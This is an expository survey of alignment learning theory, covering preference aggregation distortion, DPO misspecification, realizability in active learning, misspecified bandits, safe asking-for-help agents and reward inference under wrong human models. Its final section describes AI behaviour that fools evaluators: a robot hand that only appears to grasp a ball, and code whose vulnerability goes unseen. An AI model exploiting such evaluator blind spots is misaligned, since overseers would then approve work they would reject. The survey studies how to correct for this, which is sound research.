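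| k | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper bound with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large k, the reward-model method's distortion is at least about k, twice that of Nash learning. The distortion can be far larger when the trained model must stay close to the initial one. Suppose, again with k = 5, that 3% of people value B at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2% of the time, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the initial model almost never writes C, the trained model will mostly write A or B, and training favours B even though A is worth 6.5 times as much on average. With k = 10, a similar example gives a factor of 500.

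Nash learning avoids this because it compares A and B directly. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion bound is the same no matter how close the trained model must stay to the initial model.

These are worst cases, and they depend on adding up values across people, which some philosophers and economists reject. Real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured each group's loss on held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28.

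The paper's own method can give different people different answers, based on groups that developers specify in advance and that may overlap. It reduced the figure to 1.08. In theory, it achieves the best possible worst-case factor for every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1 in any group whose members share a favourite answer. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1% of users requires about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

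### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a simple delivery game. They taught participants the scoring, such as −1 for each move and +50 for reaching the goal, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

The algorithms all use the logistic formula but apply it to different quantities. One uses the total reward along the path so far. Another uses regret, which measures how far the moves fall short of the best possible play. A path that collects a coin while driving away from the goal may do better on total reward but worse on regret.

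The table gives the share of choices that each rule predicted correctly if people applied it without error.

| Intervention | Rule | Participants (intervention / control) | Control | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity for each path | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach people the rule | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
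| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making. In a version of the game with random events, rewording did not significantly affect the accuracy of the intended rule.

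Displaying the quantities isn't practical, since it requires already knowing the reward function. Teaching is practical, and some of its effects are large. But most groups had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treat each person's answers (up to 50) as separate observations, which probably overstates the certainty of the results.

If people apply the taught rule to their own values, their answers fit the premise better and the theorem bounds the error in learning those values. If the rule makes them ignore something they care about, the theorem still holds, but it bounds the error in learning a different quantity. Participants who learned the score rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. Even without any teaching, people in the control groups followed regret more closely than the score rule. Teaching the score rule therefore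 seems to have replaced a judgment people endorsed with one they agreed with less.

A better fit to the model didn't always produce a better reward function. In most conditions, the learned reward functions led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's. But when people had learned the score rule and used it in the same game, the reward functions did worse than the control group's, even though people's answers fitted the model much better. The researchers attribute this to score comparisons not being enough to determine the reward function.

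None of these interventions addresses IIA, because people always compared two paths. The rules also differ mainly for sequences of decisions rather than single chatbot replies, where they differ less. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be training annotators on a detailed rubric. Developers could check for the problem above by asking people who never saw the rubric whether they prefer the resulting model.

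### DPO against a separate reward model

In theory, skipping the reward model makes little difference when the choice model is wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that near-duplicates reverse the same majorities under DPO, and Gölz and colleagues find that DPO has the same distortion as the two-stage method. Both results assume that the language model can represent the distributions the methods require.

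Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can also fail when the language model is less flexible, even with unlimited data from people who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. DPO can only learn rewards that correspond to some setting of the language model. If the true rewards aren't among them, DPO finds the closest match, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

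In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model initially gives them equal probabilities. It has one adjustable parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer therefore lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward. The table gives the results for β = 1.

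| Method | Comparisons in the data | Probability of the best answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | Nearly all between the answers worth 2 and 1 | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO | Equal numbers of each pair | 48% | 2.17 |
| Accurate separate reward model | Enough of each pair | 67% | 2.42 |

With the unbalanced data, people keep choosing the first answer over the third. DPO raises θ to fit these choices, which makes the best answer less likely and leaves the model worse than before training. A separate reward model can store all three rewards, so the second stage of training can correctly lower θ. Gopalan and Chowdhury's group proves that the two-stage method never lowers the average reward in this setting, a guarantee DPO lacks.

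The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the DPO loss so that the language model's parameters don't have to account for every difference in reward. In the paper's tests on language models, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

The advantage of two stages depends on the reward model being accurate where the language model isn't flexible enough. Li and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the second stage shrinks at a rate of 1/√n with n training prompts, under a weaker coverage condition than earlier work needed. But they assume that training uses the true rewards, so their bound doesn't account for errors in a learned reward model.

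## Realizability: whether the right rule is among those considered

DPO failed in the three-answer example because no setting of the language model matched the true rewards. Many efficiency guarantees exclude this problem by assuming realizability, which means that the correct rule is in the hypothesis class, the set of rules the learner considers. If a person labels replies as acceptable or unacceptable, exact realizability means that some rule in the class matches the person's label on every reply. If the learner is estimating a reward function, the true one must be in the class. For example, Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of known features.

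A class that contains every possible rule is always realizable, but it makes learning impossible because a label on one reply gives no evidence about any other. The class must also be small enough to learn. A common measure of its size is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a harshness scale have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off rejects a mild reply and accepts a harsher one.

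### Misfit and noise

*Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) distinguishes the lowest error rate in the class, ν, from the lowest error rate of any rule. Suppose a moderator's answers vary at random, so that even the best possible rule mispredicts 4% of them. If the best rule in the class mispredicts 10%, the other 6 points arise because the class lacks a better rule. Taking the majority of several answers to each case reduces the 4%, and a richer class reduces the 6 points.

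Exact realizability of labels requires ν = 0, which rules out both noise and misfit. Theorems about preferences usually allow noise of a known form, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, but no misfit in the reward function. Approximate versions allow a small ν, or rewards that each differ by at most ε from the value given by some function in the class. "Agnostic" theorems allow any ν and compare the learner with the best rule in the class.

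### One answer that misleads the whole search

In the earlier search for a reviewer's cut-off among 1,023 replies, ten correct answers were enough to identify one of the 1,024 candidates. Suppose the right cut-off is 600, so the reviewer should accept replies 1 to 600. The algorithm first asks about reply 512, and the reviewer mistakenly rejects it. The algorithm discards every cut-off from 512 upwards and asks its other nine questions about replies below 512. The reviewer accepts all nine, so the search ends at 511. All ten answers are consistent with this cut-off, so the algorithm cannot detect the mistake from them.

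If the rejection was a slip, asking again would probably correct it. But the reviewer might reject reply 512 every time because it names a private person, even though it is mild. In that case, no cut-off matches the reviewer's rule exactly. A cut-off of 600 gets only this one reply wrong, an error rate of 0.1%, but the search finds a cut-off that gets 88 replies wrong, or 8.6%. If the reviewer would accept every reply except number 512, the search's cut-off gets half of the replies wrong.

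Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, explain that realizability lets a learner discard a rule after a single conflicting answer. Without it, the discarded rule may be the best in the class. Their own algorithm, A², is more cautious:

1. It finds the cases on which at least two of the remaining rules disagree.
2. It asks for labels on a random sample of those cases.
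3. It calculates a range for each rule's error rate, and discards a rule only if the bottom of its range is above the top of another rule's range.
4. It repeats these steps until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

In the example, A² would ask about many replies near 512, and one odd rejection among them would not eliminate the right cut-off.

### How many labels a learner needs

Let ε be the error an overseer will tolerate beyond ν. In the realizable case, finding a cut-off takes on the order of 1/ε labels if the replies to label are chosen at random, but only about log(1/ε) with binary search.

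Whether other classes allow such savings depends largely on the disagreement coefficient, θ. It is defined using the set of rules that differ from the best rule on at most a share r of cases. θ is the share of cases on which at least two rules in this set disagree, divided by r, at whichever r makes this ratio largest. A learner that has narrowed the candidates to within r of the best rule may still need labels from up to a share θr of the cases.

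For cut-offs on evenly spread replies, θ is 2. The cut-offs within 1% of the best one lie up to 1% to either side of it, so between them they disagree on 2% of replies. For linear rules on d features, with cases spread evenly in all directions, θ is on the order of √d.

θ can also be very large. Suppose the reviewer rejects only a narrow band in the middle of the scale, which contains 1% of replies, and the class contains every possible band. Hanneke's formula gives θ = 100. An almost empty band anywhere on the scale differs from the right one on only about 1% of replies, so the candidates disagree almost everywhere. The learner needs about 100 random labels just to find one reply that the reviewer rejects.

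Realizability alone doesn't guarantee fast learning. Sharma (2026) proves in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* that some realizable problems with linear rules require on the order of 1/ε labels, even if the learner can choose from an unlimited pool of existing cases. A learner that can invent cases needs only about log(1/ε) labels for the same problems. An overseer could have a language model write the missing cases, but Balcan and colleagues cite older evidence that people have difficulty labelling artificial examples.

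When ν is above zero, the number of questions needed includes another term. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) proves that for any class of VC dimension d ≥ 2, some problems force every active learner to ask on the order of dν²/ε² questions. The corresponding figure for labels on randomly chosen examples is dν/ε². The table ignores constants and uses d = 10 and ν = 5%.

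| Extra error allowed, ε | Favourable realizable case, d ln(1/ε) | Active learning with ν = 5% | Random labels with ν = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 37 | 40 | 800 |
| 1% | 46 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 25,000 | 500,000 |

An overseer who tolerates an extra error ε close to ν loses little from the failure of realizability. But dividing ε by 10 multiplies the number of questions by 100.

The proof uses a problem in which most cases are obvious and the rest are close calls. With ν = 5% and ε = 1%, the close calls make up 14% of cases and fall into d − 1 groups. In each group, the person gives one of the two answers 64% of the time, and the learner needs on the order of 50 questions to find out which. The best rule here is in the class, so all of its errors come from noise. But a person with a fixed opinion on every case could produce the same pattern if those opinions depended on details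 the rules ignore.

Close calls matter less if the learner may decline to answer them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that abstention can restore fast rates.

Older general upper bounds multiplied the dν²/ε² term by the disagreement coefficient θ. With θ = 100 and ν = 5%, the result is five times the number of labels needed when cases are chosen at random, so these bounds did not guarantee any saving. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed the coefficient from this leading term. For every class, active learning therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 1/ν when ε is small, which is about 20 when the best rule errs on 5% of cases and about 3 when it errs on 30%. Other terms may still matter when ε is larger.

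Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same class and distribution of cases. To get an error within a constant factor of ν, their algorithm needs at most about log|H| times as many questions, where |H| is the number of rules. For 1,024 cut-offs, log|H| is about 7.

The savings on real data are useful but far from exponential. Beygelzimer and colleagues request a label for each case with some probability p and weight that label by 1/p, so that the labelled cases represent the whole pool on average. On five standard datasets, a version of this method used 18% to 60% fewer labels than labelling every case, and its error rate was at most 0.8 percentage points higher.

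### Linear rewards that are slightly wrong

In a linear bandit, a learner repeatedly picks one of k actions and sees a noisy reward. It assumes that each action's true reward is a weighted sum of d features. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies the case where every true reward is only within ε of such a sum. The learner can then check just a few actions and always find one whose reward is within about ε√d of the best.

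The square root comes from adding many small errors. Suppose there are 50 features, and the learner knows the rewards of 50 answers that each have one feature at strength 1. A new answer has all 50 features at strength 1/√50, or about 0.14. The linear model predicts its reward as 0.14 times the sum of the 50 known rewards. If each known reward is 0.1 above its linear value, the prediction is off by 50 × 0.14 × 0.1 ≈ 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an error of 0.1 changes a 50% choice probability to 52.5%, while an error of 0.7 changes it to 67%. Collecting more human judgments doesn't remove this error, because it doesn't come from noise.

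Lattimore and colleagues choose the actions to check with the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which Dope also uses. This keeps the magnification to about √d for every action. Getting within order ε of the best action can require checking nearly all the actions. With many features, thousands of actions can have feature vectors almost at right angles to one another, so a linear model can give one action a high reward and all the others rewards close to zero. If the others' true rewards are exactly zero, trying them doesn't reveal which action is the good one.

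A single exception can also defeat an algorithm designed for linear rewards. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with the optimal regret rate on linear problems has regret proportional to the number of rounds on some problem where only one action departs from linearity. To be that efficient on linear problems, the algorithm must try an action only a few times when the rewards of other actions suggest it is poor, so it doesn't discover that the exceptional action is the best one.

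These are worst cases, and several results limit the damage:

- *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds a threshold at about Δ/√d, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best actions. Efficient learning is possible if the misfit is smaller than this. With 50 features and a gap of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.07, ignoring constants and logarithms.
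- Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, prove that a standard algorithm still has regret of order √T over T rounds if the misfit for each action is proportional to how much worse that action is than the best. Large errors about bad answers are then harmless.
- *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) adjusts an algorithm by widening its margins of error to allow for misfit. This requires a known upper limit on the misfit. Without such a limit, the linear assumption is no help at all.

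The penalty can be much larger for sequences of decisions. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that learning with a good but imperfect set of features can require exponentially more data than learning with a perfect one.

### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't learn by trial and error because some mistakes are irreversible. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a human mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. Multiplying the probabilities for the actions taken gives the chance of getting through all T rounds safely. Regret is the mentor's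 chance minus the agent's.

The guarantee has two main premises:

- **The mentor's policy.** The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. The class must be simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are sufficiently spread out.
- **Local generalization.** If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

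The agent keeps a weight for each policy in the class and lowers it when the policy conflicts with the mentor's answers. It uses the weights to propose an action. It takes that action if the mentor has already shown it in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random times so that it can update the weights. The first premise limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the second limits the harm from each departure. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero as T grows.

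Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents whose actions affect later situations and who must also earn rewards. Over T rounds, the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. If we ignore constants, the agent needs 10¹² rounds to reduce its rate of asking to 1% when n = 2, and 10⁴⁴ when n = 10. They acknowledge that the bound is barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that an initial dataset could improve it.

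The 2024 paper also proves that the agent can fail almost completely if the mentor's policy could be anything. Suppose the situations lie on a line with 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. Over a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 questions, so it must guess in at least 90% of sections. A wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe on average, which is low enough to satisfy local generalization with L = 1. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, which leaves it a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

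The agent's class of policies can also be too small to contain the mentor's. Suppose every policy in it differs from the mentor's in at least 1% of situations. Over a million rounds, the agent could depart from the mentor's policy about 10,000 times. With n = 2 and L = 1, each departure under the 2025 algorithm can add as much as 0.01 to the risk, so the proof allows up to 100 expected catastrophes and no longer guarantees safety. A mentor who sometimes answers the same situation differently also violates the premise, because the proofs require the class to contain a policy that predicts every answer.

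Without local generalization, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can reliably avoid catastrophe in this case while asking few questions, even if it knows a learnable class that contains the mentor's policy. Local generalization also requires a sensible measure of similarity. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure must treat them as different. The algorithm needs this measure to be exact, which the 2025 paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built such a detector.

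### Testing the assumption on human judgments

Exact realizability is almost certainly false for human judgments, since people can always have a reason that the class leaves out, so what matters in practice is the size of the misfit.

A learner can't use the labels it chose to collect to tell whether the right rule is among those it is considering. In the search for a cut-off, all ten labels fitted a rule that was wrong about 88 replies. An overseer needs to check a separate random sample. A random sample of 30 replies would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of those 88 errors.

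Confirming high accuracy takes many more labels. To be 95% confident that a rule's error rate is below 0.1%, an overseer needs about 3,000 random labels with no errors. This number grows like 1/ε as the error bound ε shrinks, so an overseer who verifies the result loses much of the label saving from active learning. Balcan and colleagues also note that finding a good rule can take fewer labels than measuring how good it is.

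With preference data, the error on held-out comparisons includes both misfit and noise. The ceiling on a model's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree, though researchers often treat the two as equal. If 80% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, two random people agree 68% of the time, while a model that predicts the majority's choice is right 80% of the time. Agreement is also 68% if people are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but then no model can be right more than 68% of the time. In general, if the agreement rate is a, the ceiling is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

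OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose judgments were not in the training data about 70% of the time. By the formula above, the ceiling was between 73% and 84%, so the models fell short by 3 to 14 points. Some of this shortfall may come from limited data rather than misfit. Collecting several judgments on each pair would locate the ceiling more precisely. Researchers could then add training data until accuracy stops rising and treat most of the remaining gap as misfit.

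They can also fit a richer class to the same data. If the richer class predicts held-out choices better, the smaller one was missing something. Otherwise, both classes may still be missing the same feature.

Benchmark scores are weaker evidence because they depend heavily on the choice of test cases. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench, partly because most of the new questions have four answers instead of two. Both benchmarks mostly use questions with a clearly better answer, so they contain few of the contested cases where human judgments are hardest to fit.

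Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Training moves a language model towards answers with high predicted rewards, so errors about a few of those answers can do more harm than many errors about low-scoring ones. A better test would be to have people judge a random sample of the trained model's answers. This would reveal answers that the reward model overvalues, but not good answers that it undervalues, because the trained model rarely produces them. The sample should therefore also include answers from other models and from people.

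## Reward inference with a wrong model of the person

Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour requires both realizability and a choice model that correctly describes how rewards lead to behaviour. If either assumption is false, more data can make the learner more confident without making it more accurate.

### Growing confidence in a false candidate

Suppose a person picks answer A over answer B 60% of the time, but the learner considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%, and starts with even odds. By Bayes' rule, after 100 answers split 60 to 40, the odds in favour of 50% are

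0.5¹⁰⁰ / (0.8⁶⁰ × 0.2⁴⁰) ≈ 4,700 to 1.

After 1,000 answers with the same split, they are about 5 × 10³⁶ to 1, and 50% is still false.

With independent answers and a finite list of candidates, belief concentrates on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whether or not that candidate is true. If the true share is p and a candidate predicts q, the divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is 0.020 for the 50% candidate and 0.105 for the 80% one, so each answer adds an average of 0.085 to the log odds in favor of the 50% candidate.

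The best available prediction can still be a poor guide to the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a prediction of 50% implies that the person values A and B equally, so an agent relying on it would choose B whenever B is slightly cheaper. If the person picked A 67% of the time instead, the learner would predict 80% and infer a reward difference of 1.39, about twice the true difference of 0.71.

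The odds only compare the candidates with each other, so they don't reveal the problem. A test of absolute fit does reveal it, because if the true share were 50%, the chance of 600 or more picks of A in 1,000 would be less than one in a billion.

### Which errors in the behaviour model matter

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from sequences of actions. The learner needs a behaviour model, which plays the role of the choice model. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how consistently the person chooses the better action.

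*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors each standard model of the person tolerates, given unlimited data.

| The learner assumes that people | The learned reward has the right best policies if | It ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Always act optimally | The model is exactly right | No guarantee, even with the right model |
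| Are Boltzmann-rational | People take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple condition | Only the weight on the bonus is wrong |

A wrong β is harmless because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which doesn't change the ranking.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the best policies under a fairly mild condition, but people with a systematic bias can violate it. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than switching from one bias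 to another did when the learner knew which bias the person had.

A person's biases are difficult to learn from the same data used to infer their reward. Someone who picks A 60% of the time may like A and make random errors, or like B and tend to choose against their own interest. Both explanations predict the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate a person's reward from their behaviour model.

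### When small errors stay small

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this. It measures model error by KL divergence and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

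When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one setting, 0.9. It infers that the person likes high settings. But suppose people who like low settings have a quirk that the learner's model omits, and one time in a thousand they set the dial to within a trillionth of 0.9. The KL divergence between their behaviour with and without the quirk is only about 0.02. Yet a setting of exactly 0.9 is now hundreds of millions of times more likely to come from someone who likes low settings than from someone who likes high ones.

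Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions in the data. It would also have to produce most of the data. The chance of ten such settings in a row is about 10⁻³⁰.

The encouraging result requires each action's log probability to curve downwards by at least c in every direction as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

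For example, suppose A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people pick A 70% of the time, but because of a bias they pick it only 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.023. The learner infers a reward difference of 0.41, a squared error of about 0.2. If reward differences can be as large as 3, c is at most 0.045, so the bound is at least 1.0, well above the actual squared error. Because the bound is on the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the error the bound allows.

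The curvature condition is strict because it must hold for every action separately. A comparison of two answers can't satisfy it when two or more reward weights are unknown, since one comparison gives no information about some combinations of weights. A condition on the average curvature over many comparisons would be more realistic. In the paper's experiments, the learner had to infer only one number.

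One of these experiments used data from 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. They tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate this play, then gave the learner a series of behaviour models that ran from near-optimal play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the landing pad was. This is encouraging, but each model in the series was a mixture that included the true behaviour. Researchers who revise a model by studying people have no guarantee that their changes will bring it closer to how people actually behave.

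In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to the squared distance itself because it can disagree with how the rewards rank the options. For two options, rewards of 0.01 and 0 are close to rewards of 0 and 0.01 even though the rankings are opposite, and rewards of 1 and 0 are far from rewards of 100 and 0 even though the rankings are the same. Skalse and Abate's own distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite.

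No continuous behaviour model is robust by this measure. However small the change in behaviour, it can cause one reward function to be mistaken for another at a distance close to 1. This is because someone who barely prefers A behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers B. The measure doesn't account for the strength of a preference, so mistaking one for the other counts as a complete reversal, although it may do almost no harm. The result is more worrying when people care a great deal but answer almost at random, for example because they don't understand the question.

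Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. Suppose a person values next year's rewards at 99% of this year's and is indifferent to an investment that costs 9,900 now and pays 10,000 in a year. A learner that knows the payoff but assumes 98% infers a cost of 9,800. An agent that plans with this inferred cost and the correct 99% values the investment at 100 and would give up something worth 50 to make it.

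If the agent plans with the same wrong 98%, the two errors cancel and the agent is indifferent, like the person. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the errors cancel in general as long as the environment stays the same. The danger comes from using the inferred reward in a new environment, but being able to do that is the main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour.

Hong and colleagues bound the effect of a wrong discount factor when rewards are limited in size. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their bound on the divergence is 200. A divergence of 0.02 was enough to move a choice from 70% to 60%, so this bound is too loose to be useful. The two papers are therefore compatible, and neither gives an overseer a strong guarantee with realistic discount factors.

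### Missing features and options that people never considered

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot whose candidate reward functions all leave out something its user cares about. For example, the user pushes the robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the candidates includes distance to the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner still interprets each push as evidence for one of its candidates.

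The method infers β along with the reward. If the person's actions look far from optimal under every candidate reward, the estimate of β falls, and the robot treats the low estimate as a sign that none of the candidates explains the input.

Suppose the robot considers only whether the user wants the arm further from their body or closer to it. Of 20 pushes, 11 move it away and 9 bring it closer. If the robot assumes that people push in the right direction 90% of the time, it calculates odds of 81 to 1 that the user wants the arm further away. If it also considers the possibility that the pushes are unrelated to this preference, and gives that even prior odds, it ends up favouring that explanation by about 6,000 to 1. Its belief about the preference then stays close to even.

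Bobu and colleagues tested the method on users' demonstrations and in a study in which people physically corrected a robot arm. They report promising results, but the tasks involved only motion planning with few features. They also point out that a robot may explain an action fairly well with the wrong features and treat the remaining mismatch as noise. This becomes more likely as the set of candidates grows, so the robot needs more varied input to detect that no candidate fits all of it. A low β also doesn't show whether a feature is missing or the person is clumsy.

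A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. Suppose a chatbot displays four equally good answers, but users read only the first two and so never choose the others. A learner that assumes users compared all four will assign lower and lower rewards to the unread answers as it gets more data. This differs from the context effects discussed earlier, in which seeing an extra option changes a person's choice.

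### Feedback that is biased on a hidden share of questions

Errors may also be confined to certain questions. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased on a share α of contexts and uninformative on the rest. The proof compares two possible worlds, whose reward functions are opposite on the biased contexts and identical elsewhere. Let g be the loss from using the best policy for the wrong world, and ε the distance of the answers on biased contexts from a 50–50 split. After n random contexts, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is no less than

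(g/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε).

The argument has three steps.

1. Each answer on a biased context adds at most κ to the KL divergence between the two worlds' data. Other answers add nothing.
2. About nα of the n contexts are biased, so the total divergence is at most nακ.
3. By a standard inequality, any method then picks the wrong world with probability at least e^(−nακ)/4.

If 1% of contexts are biased and the answers on them split 60–40, reducing the loss to 1% of g takes at least 4,000 contexts.

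Gaikwad then adds a "calibration oracle" that flags the biased contexts. The learner asks people only about those and follows the majority. In the example, 23,000 contexts are enough on average. The lower bound without the oracle and the upper bound with it both grow like 1/(αε²), so they don't prove that the oracle reduces the number of contexts. The lower bound even applies to a learner that already knows which contexts are biased, because it covers methods designed for these two particular worlds. The oracle clearly reduces the number of human answers needed, since people are asked about only about 230 of the 23,000 contexts.

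The construction has a more serious problem. Suppose the biased contexts are medical questions with one confident reply and one cautious reply. The confident reply is better in the first world, and the cautious one is better in the second. By Gaikwad's definition, people favour the better reply 60% of the time in the first world and 40% in the second, so they favour the confident reply 60% of the time in both. Because the answers are statistically identical, no number of them can distinguish the worlds, even if the biased contexts are flagged.

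The proof instead assumes that people favour the confident reply 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other, so they usually favour the better reply in both worlds. The theorem is therefore about rare questions where the evidence is weak but points in the right direction, a difficulty that more answers overcome.

If a person's answers really are biased, the overseer doesn't know in which direction, but a few trustworthy answers can show it. If experts are right 90% of the time and make independent errors, the majority of five is right 99% of the time. Those five answers show the direction of only one bias, though. If there are 50 kinds of medical question, each with its own bias, the overseer needs 250 expert answers and has to know what the 50 kinds are.

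### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Bias can arise when evaluators misunderstand what they see. In a 2017 simulation, people watched a video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it appeared to be holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such approval as a judgment of what the person believed had happened.

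In this theory, the value of an AI behaviour is a weighted sum of its features. The evaluator applies the same weights to the features they believe the behaviour has. If the learner knows both the true features and the believed ones, it can solve for the weights.

In one example, the evaluator reviews code. Suppose valid code is worth 5 and a security vulnerability subtracts 10. The evaluator misses the vulnerability in one valid program and scores it 5, but notices the vulnerability in another valid program and scores it −5. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw both vulnerabilities averages the two scores and infers a penalty of only 5. A learner with a correct model of what the evaluator believed infers a value of 5 for validity from the first score and a penalty of 10 from the second. It therefore correctly values the first program at −5, although the evaluator scored it 5.

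If the evaluator never notices any vulnerability, the scores contain no information about this weight, and even a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits them. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the true value of every behaviour whose features are a linear combination of the feature lists that the evaluator believed they saw. The evaluator can therefore make mistakes, but must sometimes notice each kind of problem. Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In another example, the learner can infer a child's tastes from four stories, or from three if it already knows how two of those tastes are related.

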